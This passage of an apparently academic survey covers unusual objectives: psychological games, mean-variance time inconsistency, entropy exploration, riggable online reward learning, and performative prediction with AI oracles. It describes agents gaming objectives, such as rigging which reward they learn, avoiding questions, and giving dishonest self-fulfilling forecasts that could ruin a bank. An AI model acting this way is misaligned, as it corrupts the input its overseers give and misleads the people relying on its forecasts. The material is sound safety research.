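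One explanation is that people want money but don't want to look like liars, and a 4 looks less suspicious than a 5. If so, it should matter whether anyone else sees the roll. Gneezy and colleagues (2018) tested this and found that when the observer could see both the roll and the report, people moved towards either telling the truth or lying as much as possible. The observer made no moves in the game, and in ordinary game theory, what people learn after the last move can't affect how anyone plays.

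In another test, Aina and colleagues found that people playing the ultimatum game rejected greedy offers more often when they responded to an actual offer than when they committed to a response beforehand. If they cared only about the final division, the timing should not have mattered. Anger is a possible explanation, since people aren't yet frustrated when they commit.

In their survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg conclude that guilt, anger, reciprocity and concern for reputation probably all matter, and that researchers should study when each one does. They reject the criticism that the theory can explain almost anything, because particular models make predictions that experiments can test. But they think it is rarely justified to assume that players' beliefs are correct. Dufwenberg co-wrote several of the supporting experiments, so the survey partly assesses his own work.

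### Goals about knowledge

In GDL-III, a player knows whatever follows logically from its observations, so an objective can refer to a player's knowledge without these difficulties. The rules do this with the condition `knows`.

Suppose an opponent secretly chooses red, green or blue, and a spy asks about one colour at a time and gets truthful answers. The spy wins by finding out the colour:

```
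code(?c) <= true(hidden(?c)).
goal(spy, 100) <= colour(?c), knows(spy, code(?c)).
```

If the answer for red is "no", the code could still be green or blue, so the spy doesn't yet know it. If the answer for green is also "no", the spy knows the code is blue. A program playing the spy might assign blue a 90% probability after the first answer because this opponent usually chooses blue, but the spy still wouldn't know the code.

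The players' policies don't affect the score, because `knows` covers every legal choice the opponent could have made, however unlikely. But to calculate the score, a program has to check every history that would have looked the same to the spy, not just the final colour and the spy's last question. Ten hidden choices of three colours each give 3^10 = 59,049 combinations to check at the start.

This kind of knowledge can't express the wish to surprise someone with a gift. The rules allow both flowers and chocolates, so the recipient never knows which it will be before it arrives. If the sender's goal were to send something the recipient did not know about, flowers would meet it even after a year of daily flowers. Surprise depends on how probable each gift seemed to the recipient, which `knows` does not measure.

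### Putting the beliefs into the state

A natural reply is to include beliefs in the state, as with hunger. In the Bravery Game, Ann could write her probability in a sealed envelope before Bob acts. If the state includes that number, Bob's payoff passes the replacement test.

This can be enough if the rules also determine how the beliefs change. Suppose the recipient expects flowers with a probability equal to the fraction of the last ten gifts that were flowers. If seven of the ten were flowers, sending flowers has a payoff of 0.3 and sending chocolates has a payoff of 0.7. The state has to include the last ten gifts in order, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible states. A planner with a fixed number of gifts to send can then work backwards from the last gift as usual.

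Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that ordinary games with incomplete information already handle beliefs about a fixed fact, such as how talented another player is.

Adding beliefs to the state doesn't help if, like an agent's own expected utility, they depend on a policy that the planner has not yet chosen. This happens when the recipient works out the sender's policy, and in Clara's case the belief is her own policy.

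Some economists avoid belief-dependent payoffs by treating the observer's belief as a move in the game and rewarding the observer for reporting it accurately. This can produce an ordinary game with the same predictions. Battigalli and Dufwenberg object that the method adds an action nobody takes, and say nobody has shown that it works for every interesting psychological game.

A program still has to find actions and beliefs that fit together. If payoffs depend on one probability, it can try 101 values from 0 to 1, solve an ordinary game for each, and look for the values at which the prediction comes true. If they depend on ten separate probabilities, the same method requires solving about 10^20 games. Better search methods can reduce that number, but they don't eliminate the search for beliefs. Chess requires no such search because its rules set the score for each outcome in advance.

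## What changes when the objective depends on the agent's policy?

Payoffs can depend on a player's policy even if nobody has any expectations. A chess player who dislikes uncertainty might judge a plan by both its average result and how much its results vary. Backward induction can then produce the wrong plan. If an agent's actions instead help determine which objective it will have, backward induction still works, but it may lead the agent to give itself an easy objective.

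### When winning makes the plan worse

Suppose a win scores 2, a draw 1 and a loss 0. An agent is about to enter an endgame. Half the time the position will be lost, and half the time the agent will be able to choose between a win and a draw. Its objective is to maximise its mean score minus the *variance*, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

| Plan for the good position | Possible scores | Mean | Variance | Mean minus variance |
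| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win | 2 or 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Draw | 1 or 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In advance, the agent prefers to plan for a draw. But if it reaches the good position, no uncertainty remains, so a win is worth 2 and a draw is worth 1. Backward induction solves this later choice first, so it selects the win and produces the plan the agent liked less in advance. Preferences that change in this way are *time-inconsistent*. They violate Hammond's condition that the choice at each point be the same as if the game began there.

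The objective also fails the replacement test. Mean minus variance is the average of

result - (result - mean)²,

so a loss contributes -1 if the agent planned to win the good position and -0.25 if it planned to draw it. The agent had no choice in the lost position, and the two losses have identical histories. They differ only in what the agent would have done in the other position.

An agent can dislike risk without having this problem. If a win had a fixed utility of 1.2, a draw 1 and a loss 0, the agent would gain less from turning a draw into a win than from turning a loss into a draw. It would still prefer the win, both in advance (0.6 against 0.5) and on arrival (1.2 against 1). Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, note that a planner can handle any fixed utility of the total reward by adding the running total to the state.

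When the objective includes variance, an agent that has done unexpectedly well may try to lose some of its gains. In one example, an agent receives 0 or 1 points with equal probability and can then take or refuse one more. If the variance has to be zero, the agent should take the point after a 0 and refuse it after a 1, so that its total is always 1.

Choosing at random between actions can help too. Suppose the variance may be at most 0.5, and the agent can choose either a certain 0 or a gamble with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. It can't always gamble, but if it gambles a quarter of the time, its mean is 0.25 and its variance is about 0.44.

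### How hard the planning is

Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that it is *NP-hard* to decide whether any policy has a mean of at least one given number and a variance of at most another. This means that a fast general method for this problem would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists.

Their proof uses a simple game that, half the time, ends immediately with a score of 0. Otherwise, the agent goes through a list of positive whole numbers and adds each one to its score or subtracts it. The variance is zero only if every possible total is 0. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the agent can reach 0 by adding the first two and subtracting the third. For a long list of large numbers, nobody knows a fast way to tell whether they can cancel.

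An agent that wanted the highest average would add every number. An agent that considered only the future once it reached the list could follow any definite plan, because the result of each would be certain. The problem is hard because the total has to match the result of a branch that did not happen.

This proof relies on large numbers. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give practical algorithms for rewards that are small whole numbers, provided the agent can randomise and base its choices on the running total. They prove that the problem is hard even with small numbers if the agent can use only the time and the current state.

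### Commitment, later selves and larger states

The agent in the endgame could commit in advance to the best plan, and it would then take the draw and get the full 0.25. But it needs something to hold it to the plan, since it will want to win when the time comes. Losing a fixed number of points lowers the mean without changing the variance, so before the endgame the agent would give up as much as 0.25 points to have its winning move removed.

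Another approach treats the agent at each moment as a separate player. *Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Linear--Quadratic Control under Constraint* (2017) traces this idea to the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s. The agent looks for a plan that none of its later selves would want to change, rather than the best plan. In the endgame, the later self wins, so the earlier self has to accept a plan worth 0. If the earlier self could avoid the endgame and take a certain 0.1, it would, even though the commitment plan is worth more.

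Researchers have applied this approach widely to investment, where mean and variance are standard measures of a portfolio. According to *Variance strikes back* (2025), which extends the approach to games with several such investors, Suleyman Basak and Georgy Chabakauri were among the first to do so. When time is continuous, departing from a plan for a single moment doesn't affect the result, so *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) compares the plan with alternatives that depart from it for a short interval and then return to it.

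*Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (2016) explains that an equilibrium replaces an optimal plan because a plan that is best today may not be best tomorrow, so "optimal" no longer has a clear meaning. But a game can have several equilibria, which is a difficulty when there is only one decision-maker. The 2017 paper remarks that it is still unclear which definition of a solution is best.

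A larger state can make backward induction work again. In *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023), the state is a probability distribution over positions. Before the endgame, that state is "half lost, half winnable". The agent chooses what to do in every position at once, and the result is either "half 0, half 2" or "half 0, half 1". Each final distribution has a fixed score, its mean minus its variance, so backward induction finds the same plan the agent would commit to at the start.

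This state includes what happens in the branches that did not occur, which is the information missing in the example of the mother with one treat. The temptation remains, though, because an agent that can see it has reached the winnable position must still act as if it might be in the lost one. The method also requires a computation that *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) calls intractable, because there is a continuous range of possible distributions.

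Xia and Yu use a smaller state and a guess. They replace the unknown mean with a fixed number *y*, so each final total *X* scores

X - (X - y)².

This score is fixed, so a planner that tracks the running total can work backwards from the end. If *y* is 0.5, a win in the endgame scores 2 - 2.25 = -0.25 and a draw scores 1 - 0.25 = 0.75, so the agent chooses the draw. The average squared distance from *y* is smallest when *y* is the mean, so the best plan for the best *y* is also the best plan under the original objective.

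To find *y*, their algorithm solves the game for one guess, replaces the guess with the mean of the resulting plan, and repeats. It can stop before it finds the best plan. Suppose the endgame is lost only 40% of the time. Planning to draw is then worth 0.36 and planning to win is worth 0.24. But if the first guess is 1.2, the algorithm plans to win. The mean of that plan is also 1.2, so the search ends there.

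Xia and Yu prove that their algorithm always reaches a local optimum, a plan that small changes can't improve, and they give a condition under which it finds the best plan overall. In their tests, it always found the best plan for investing and managing queues, but only local optima for managing warehouse stock.

### Visiting every room

Some objectives judge where a policy takes the agent, rather than how many points it earns. For example, an agent exploring a building might aim to spend equal time in every part of it. A common measure of evenness is *entropy*. If *d*(*s*) is the fraction of time the agent spends in state *s*, the entropy is

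-Σ d(s) log d(s).

With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 1 bit if the agent divides its time equally between two rooms and 0 if it stays in one.

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, describe an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to tour both. Suppose its policy can use its current position, but not the time or where it has been. The best it can do is toss a coin whenever it is between the rooms. It then visits both rooms half the time and the same room twice otherwise. (Mutti and colleagues say that "left twice", "right twice" and "each once" are equally likely, but two fair tosses make the last twice as likely as either of the others.)

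Treating each room as a single state, there are two ways to score such an agent:

| Policy | Entropy of the average over many runs | Average entropy of a single run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always go left | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each time | 1 | 0.5 |
| Go left, then right | 1 | 1 |

The scores in the middle column depend on the policy. A run that visits the left room twice can come from a policy with perfect coverage or from one that fails completely, depending on the policy's other runs. The last column scores each run separately, so anyone with a record of the run can calculate its entropy. That objective passes the replacement test if we count the whole history as the outcome.

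If each state had a fixed reward, the two methods of scoring would always agree, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers often optimise the average over infinitely many runs even when the agent will have only one, as when someone uses a trading strategy once with real money.

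The objective that passes the test is the harder one to plan for. To maximise the entropy of the average, a program can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Linear equations determine which frequencies are possible, and a standard optimisation method can search the possible ones. Searching over frequencies helps because, as *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) shows, entropy is not a concave function of the policy itself, so a local optimum found by searching over policies may not be the best one.

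For a single run, the planner can score each complete history by its entropy and work backwards, but the state has to include everywhere the agent has been. With three states and nine steps, there can be 3^9 = 19,683 complete histories. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general. For example, if the agent has exactly as many steps as there are states, perfect coverage requires a route that visits every state once, and finding such a route through a network is NP-hard.

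A short memory is sometimes enough for an agent to explore well. In a small test with three states, an agent that remembered only its last two positions could explore perfectly. In another test, where the agent had to reach the far end of a river against the current, anything less than a complete memory made its coverage worse.

The difference between the two objectives shrinks as the number of runs grows. The second paper by Mutti and colleagues gives an upper limit on the loss from optimising the wrong one, and this limit halves when the number of runs quadruples. They also tested three small problems with a single run. In one, an agent had 12 steps to copy an expert who spent a third of the time in one state and two-thirds in another. The policy designed for one run matched the expert exactly every time, while the policy designed for infinitely many runs sometimes failed. They deliberately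 chose very simple problems, so the results don't show how large the loss would be in a realistic task.

### Who decides what the agent wants?

So far, the objective has been fixed in advance, even when it was a function of the whole policy. But programmers sometimes have a program learn its objective from people while it acts on what it has already learned. The program's actions can then affect which objective it learns.

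Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe this kind of learning as a rule that takes a complete history *h* and gives each possible reward function R a probability P(R | *h*). The agent's score for the history is

Σ P(R | h) · R(h),

where the sum runs over the possible reward functions. This score depends only on the history, so it passes the replacement test if the outcome is the whole history, and a planner can work backwards as usual. But the agent's own actions are part of the history, so it may be able to choose actions that lead to a more generous reward function. Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can detect this from the combined score alone, which is why they study the learning process.

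They define three terms:

- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment determines the probability of each reward function, and the agent's history only provides evidence about the environment. If μ stands for a possible environment, P(R | *h*) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | *h*).
- A process is *unriggable* if, at every point, the average reward function the agent can expect to end up with is the same for all policies. The average of two equally likely reward functions gives each history half of its reward under one plus half of its reward under the other.
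- A process is *riggable* if some choice of policy changes that average.

### Swapping sides without swapping seats

In the chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays White or Black. On heads, the agent plays White and gets 1 if White wins and 0 otherwise. On tails, it plays Black and gets 0 if White wins and 1 otherwise. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two objectives but not the two sides. If it does, then on heads it still plays White but gets 1 only if White doesn't win.

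The process is unriggable, because each objective has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps. But the agent has good reason to swap, since losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Suppose it wins half of its games when it tries to win, and loses 95% of them when it tries to lose. Ignoring draws, swapping raises its average score from 0.5 to 0.95.

Unriggability fixes how often the agent gets each objective, but not which objective goes with which side of the coin. An uninfluenceable process would prevent the swap. If the coin lands heads, the environment is the same whether or not the agent swapped, so the objective would have to be the same too.

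The swap doesn't affect the rules of chess. It changes only which result the agent wants in each role.

### Asking a parent for career advice

Their main example is a child who could become a banker or a doctor, and who adopts whichever objective the first parent they ask recommends. Being a banker is easier, so it earns 10 under the banker objective, while being a doctor earns 1 under the doctor objective. Whether the child can manipulate this process depends on what the parents might say:

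| What the child believes | Type of process |
| --- | --- |
| The parents agree, with equal chances of "banker" and "doctor" | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | riggable |

A child asks one parent which career to pursue and follows the answer. If the parents always agree, the answer was already settled before the child asked. But if the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

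In the independent case, each objective has a probability of one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes the banker objective certain, so its probability in that world must be 1. Asking the father makes the doctor objective certain, so its probability in the same world must also be 1. The two objectives can't both have a probability of 1, so the process is not uninfluenceable.

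A riggable process can make an agent accept a worse result under every objective it might have. Suppose asking the mother costs 1 point whichever career the child ends up with:

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score under the banker objective | 9 | 10 |
| Score under the doctor objective | 0 | 1 |
| Objective the child gets | banker | doctor |
| Child's actual score | 9 | 1 |

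The child asks the mother, even though asking the father is better under both objectives. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this can't happen with an unriggable process. They also prove that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be replaced with others that make the best policy behave this way.

### How the two properties are related

Every uninfluenceable learning process is unriggable, because if the environment determines the objective, the agent's policy can affect how much it learns but not what it should expect to learn on average.

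The converse is true in a weaker sense. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, provided they may enlarge the set of possible environments. The two processes give every policy the same value, so the same policies are best under both.

The new process may use strange objectives. For the parents who answer independently, it uses these:

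- If both parents would say "banker", the objective is 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward.
- If both would say "doctor", the same formula applies with the two rewards exchanged.
- If they would disagree, the objective is half of each reward.

When the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the average of the two possible objectives is the banker reward, as in the original process.

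In the chess example, the new set of environments includes some in which the coin lands heads if the agent swaps and tails if it doesn't. The theorem therefore doesn't make the swap harmless. An agent with the new process has the same reason to swap as before, even though the environment now determines its objective.

### Learning to avoid the question

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a grid with four columns and three rows. The father stands one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east. Money lies one square north and a stethoscope one square south. Reaching the money earns 10 under the banker objective, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor objective, and each step subtracts 0.1. If the agent skips the question, it scores the average of the two objectives.

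They trained a standard agent with *Q-learning*, a method that learns by trial and error how valuable each action is in each state. They compared it with an agent whose objective was whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asked her. They treated her answer as correct and repeated each test 1,000 times. The best policies have these values:

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its own score | Its score by the mother's answer | Other agent's score |
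| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | asks the father, then follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, but unknown | asks the father, then follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes four steps asking a question whose answer it can predict, because the banker objective becomes certain only once the agent hears the answer. In the second row, it avoids the question because the answer would lower its score. It takes the money and counts half of the 10 points, although both parents would have told it to become a doctor.

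The process in the third row is unriggable, but the agent asks the father because he is closer, and it follows the wrong advice when the parents disagree. Only the uninfluenceable process in the last row gives both agents the same result.

Anyone could calculate these values by hand from the grid, but the experiment shows that an ordinary learning method finds the policies by itself, although it was slow when the answers were independent.

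### Using a default policy

The other agent in the experiment used a general method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a *default policy*, and the agent's objective is whatever it would have been if the agent had followed that policy. In the experiment, the default was to walk straight to the mother. The agent doesn't have to follow the default, and it can use anything it observes as evidence about what would have happened if it had.

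Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. If an agent's objective is the message that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the message itself, but if the objective is the message that would have been there had nobody turned the agent on, writing a new one doesn't change the objective. In the chess example, if the default were not to swap, an agent that plays White would want White to win, whatever it did before the toss.

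Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the repair to a robot at a concert. At the entrance, the robot can give a visitor an "18 and over" wristband, refuse one, or ask for identification, which costs it 1 point. Half the visitors are adults, and two-thirds of visitors look the right age. There is a 1% chance that a human will check the visitor afterwards, correct any mistake with the wristband and deduct a point for it. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without.

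The robot averages 149/300, or about 0.5 points per visitor, if it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody. It therefore gives everybody a wristband and serves almost everyone, including about 99% of the teenagers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke choose "always ask for identification" as the default policy. Under that policy, a visitor would have a wristband exactly when they were an adult. The robot's reward at the bar now depends on whether the visitor is an adult, so handing out extra wristbands no longer helps. The robot gives wristbands to people who look old enough and serves those it believes are adults. The default would be a bad policy to follow, averaging -1 point, but the robot only has to work out what would happen under it.

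The robot still judges age poorly after the repair. About a third of teenagers look like adults, and it still serves nearly all of these teenagers because the expected benefit of asking for identification is too small to justify it.

### What the repair costs

The real wristband now matters to the robot only as evidence of what would have happened under the default policy. Suppose the robot serves an adult too many drinks and the manager takes away that person's wristband. If the manager would not have done this under the default policy, the robot's objective is still to serve that person. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore consider the method unsuitable when people want to control an agent through what they actually do.

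They describe an alternative in which the wristband still determines whom the robot serves. At the bar, the robot is rewarded for serving an adult and penalized for serving a teenager, but only when a human has checked the visitor's identification. The robot can't influence which visitors the human checks and usually can't tell whether a check took place, so it acts as if one had. After a check, the wristband is always correct, so the robot serves people who have one and refuses people who don't. This approach requires real, random checks, whereas the default policy can be purely imaginary.

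With a default policy, the designer also has to make more decisions in advance. If the default had been to ask the father, his answers would have been correct in the grid experiment. The designer has to define what counts as "asking" and as a "parent", and the agent needs a model of the world that can predict what would have happened under the default. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can change a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. To make it uninfluenceable, the designer must settle in advance how every later correction should count.

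## What changes when the goal is to predict correctly?

AlphaZero learns to predict results only in order to win. A weather forecaster's job is to predict, so the objective has to compare the forecast with what happens afterwards. Under a simple scoring formula, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, provided the forecast has no effect on the event. If it does, the same formula can reward a forecast they don't believe.

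### Scoring a weather forecast

Suppose a forecaster announces that it will rain tomorrow with probability *p*. Let *y* be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier score* is

(p - y)²,

and lower scores are better. A forecaster who announces 0.7 loses 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

A forecaster who believes the probability of rain is *q* expects a loss of

q(1 - p)² + (1 - q)p² = (p - q)² + q(1 - q).

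The last term measures how uncertain the weather is, and the forecaster can't change it. The term before it is zero only if *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 therefore expects a loss of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, 0.25 from reporting 0.5, and 0.30 from reporting 1. A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one.

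Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters at the US Weather Bureau to misstate what they thought. He added up the losses for "rain" and "no rain", so his numbers are twice as large as those above. In his example, ten forecasts scored 0.19. Announcing 0.3 every time, which was how often it rained, would have scored 0.42. He warned forecasters that they could not beat the score by announcing "only zeros and unities" without the skill to justify it.

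The Brier score passes the replacement test if the outcome includes the announcement. Two forecasters who announce a 0.7 chance of rain before a wet day both lose 0.09, even if one of them believed the chance was 0.9.

### When the forecast changes the event

Suppose a newspaper announces a probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run, and some readers react by withdrawing their money, so that the probability of a run becomes 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 0.5.

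The expected loss is still the squared error plus the uncertainty, but the forecaster now influences both:

| Announcement | Actual probability | Squared error | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

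The honest forecast has the worst expected score. The best announcements are 0 and 1, although the forecaster knows that the real probability will then be 0.1 or 0.9, respectively. Brier's warning about forecasts of 0 and 1 assumes that the forecast can't affect the event.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that every strictly proper rule gives better expected scores when the outcome is easier to predict. A forecaster with influence therefore has a reason to make the world more predictable, whether or not that is good for anyone. A bank-run example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, shows how this can do harm. There, the probability of a run is

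p - 1.5(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9),

so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all honest forecasts. Under the Brier score, the best announcement is 1. A run then happens 94.6% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.054. No announcement that keeps a run unlikely has an expected loss below about 0.078. The forecaster gets the best score by almost certainly ruining the bank, when an honest forecast of 0.1 would probably have left it standing.

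Planning is no harder than before, because the announcement is an ordinary move and a program can calculate the expected loss of each possible announcement. But minimizing expected loss is a different problem from finding the honest forecast. For that, the program has to search for an announcement that becomes true by being made, much as Clara had to find a self-consistent way of choosing her route.

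### Does retraining lead to honest forecasts?

The same problem arises when a lender uses a model to predict which borrowers will default. If the model rates someone as high-risk, the lender charges them more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions *performative* and distinguishes two things a designer might want. Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data once people use a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the loss.

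- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss on the data it produces itself. It minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], where *z* comes from D(θ).
- A model θ* is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that θ* produces. It minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], where *z* comes from D(θ*).

In the newspaper example, 0.5 is stable, and 0 and 1 are optimal.

People commonly respond to changing data by retraining the model on the latest results. If the newspaper starts by announcing 0, runs happen 10% of the time, so it next announces 0.1. Runs then happen 18% of the time, so it announces 0.18, and then 0.244. Each round reduces the distance from 0.5 by a fifth, and after ten rounds the announcement is about 0.446.

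Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here the data change by at most ε when the model changes by one unit. The loss has an upward curvature of at least γ, so each set of data has one clearly best model. The slope of the loss changes by at most β when the data or the model change by one unit. For the Brier score, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. In the newspaper example, ε is 0.8.

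Retraining can fail without these conditions. Suppose an event happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable forecast exists. If the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, retraining can jump between two extremes even when the model barely affects the data.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models can't be more than 2*L*ε/γ apart, where *L* limits how much the loss changes with the data. For the newspaper, this bound is 0.8 and the real distance is 0.5, so the guarantee is weak on a scale from 0 to 1. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can even have the highest loss of all, and that retraining can lead to such a model when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. The newspaper falls in this range, and retraining takes it to 0.5, the worst point in the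 table.

Miller and colleagues therefore recommend learning how the data respond to the model and then minimising the real loss. This makes sense for a lender who only wants to make few errors. But a reader who wants to know how likely a bank run is needs the stable forecast, even though it scores worst. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes retraining as still the basic method for finding stable models, along with variants that slow the process to avoid large jumps.

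### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, including the Brier score. For each rule, there are cases where only one forecast is honest and a different one scores better, even when changing the forecast shifts the probability by less than the forecast changed. They also show that, under mild conditions, if the forecast's influence is a smooth function drawn at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, excluding forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

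The error is smaller when the forecast has less influence on the outcome. Suppose a forecast of *p* makes the probability 0.65 + 0.1*p*, as in a version of Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin. The honest forecast is about 0.722. A forecast of 0.75 gets the best expected Brier score, but the actual probability is then 0.725. Oesterheld and colleagues' limit for the Brier score implies that the error in a yes-or-no forecast is at most the strength of the influence times the distance of the forecast from 0.5.

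For events with two outcomes, they found scoring rules that make the error as small as one likes. One such rule pays

e^(kp) × (1/k + y - p),

where *k* is a large positive number. This rule is strictly proper. With *k* = 80, the newspaper's best announcement is 0.55, and the actual probability is then 0.54. But the same small mistake costs about 600,000 times as much near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2, so a human forecaster would have millions of dollars at stake on one question and almost nothing on another. An AI system trained this way might learn to predict well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has extremely uneven stakes. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

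They also simulated forecasts with five outcomes under the Brier score, using 1,000 random ways in which the forecast could affect the probabilities. In the 948 runs that finished, the best report was on average a distance of 0.1 from the actual probabilities, roughly the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. These were toy problems, and in many of them the forecaster had a lot of influence, so the figure is weak evidence about real forecasts.

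A more practical suggestion is to change how the forecaster optimises. If it treats the probabilities as fixed while it chooses its report, as retraining does, it can settle only on honest forecasts, and it has no reason to prefer one honest forecast to another. In the bank-run example with three honest forecasts, retraining leads to 0.1 from any start below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any start above it, so the outcome for the bank depends on the starting forecast.

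### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

Another way to remove the incentive is to prevent the forecast from affecting the events that determine its score. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally, an answer chosen at random goes to an automatic scoring system and no human ever sees it. The oracle gets a proper score for that answer, but zero for any answer that people read, whatever happens.

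The oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Suppose the probability of a bank run is 0.2 if the newspaper prints no forecast, so the oracle announces 0.2. If readers see this, the probability rises to 0.26. The published forecast is then too low, but the oracle has no incentive to raise or lower it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 imaginary companies. If people read the oracle's forecast of a company's profit, the actual profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The oracle's error on unread forecasts fell to zero. On published forecasts it did not, and by these numbers the average squared error can't settle below about 19 for an oracle that predicts the unread profits perfectly. (A forecast that allowed for its own effect on that company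 would have been 10.5.)

The method has other costs:

- The oracle learns only from unread answers. If one answer in 100 goes unread, it gets feedback on one question in 100.
- Someone has to measure the result even when nobody has read the answer. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if people would test the treatment anyway.
- People can't put the same question to a second oracle after an answer has gone unread. If they did, the first oracle would predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer.

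*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the unread answers occur only in the model that the oracle uses for planning, so people never have to hide a real answer. The oracle still predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Such predictions are useful as warnings, since people who ask about future dangers usually want to prevent them.

### Forecasts for each possible decision

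Sometimes no forecast can be correct, because the forecast itself changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 1/2, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast above 1/2 therefore leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many.

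The forecaster can instead give two forecasts, "many cases without distancing" and "few cases with it", which are correct whatever the officials decide. This method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that if one knows only which variables can influence which, this condition is also necessary to guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

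A forecaster who knows the correct forecast may still do better by reporting a false one if the report influences the decision. Hudson repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm in which a good result has a probability of 0.5 after one action and 0.25 after the other, and the decision-maker takes whichever action has the better forecast. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster expects a loss of 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better action has only a 0.2 chance of success, the decision-maker chooses the worse one. Its result is easier to predict, so the expected loss falls to 0.1875.

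Hudson's remedy uses at least two forecasters and gives each its own score minus the average score of the others. Making the world more predictable helps every forecaster equally, so none gains an advantage from it. If the decision-maker always believes the more favourable forecast, one forecaster's false 0.2 has no effect on the decision as long as another says 0.5, and the liar loses 0.09 by comparison. Hudson proves that the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. The main proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, and the experiments use only a toy environment.

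Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies that need only one forecaster. The decision-maker can pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, plus a suitably scaled proper score. This aligns their interests, but Hudson objects that people often can't write down what they value. Alternatively, the score can estimate only the error in the forecast and leave out the uncertainty. For example, if the newspaper's forecast affects two similar banks independently, with results *y*₁ and *y*₂, the average of

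(p - y₁)(p - y₂)

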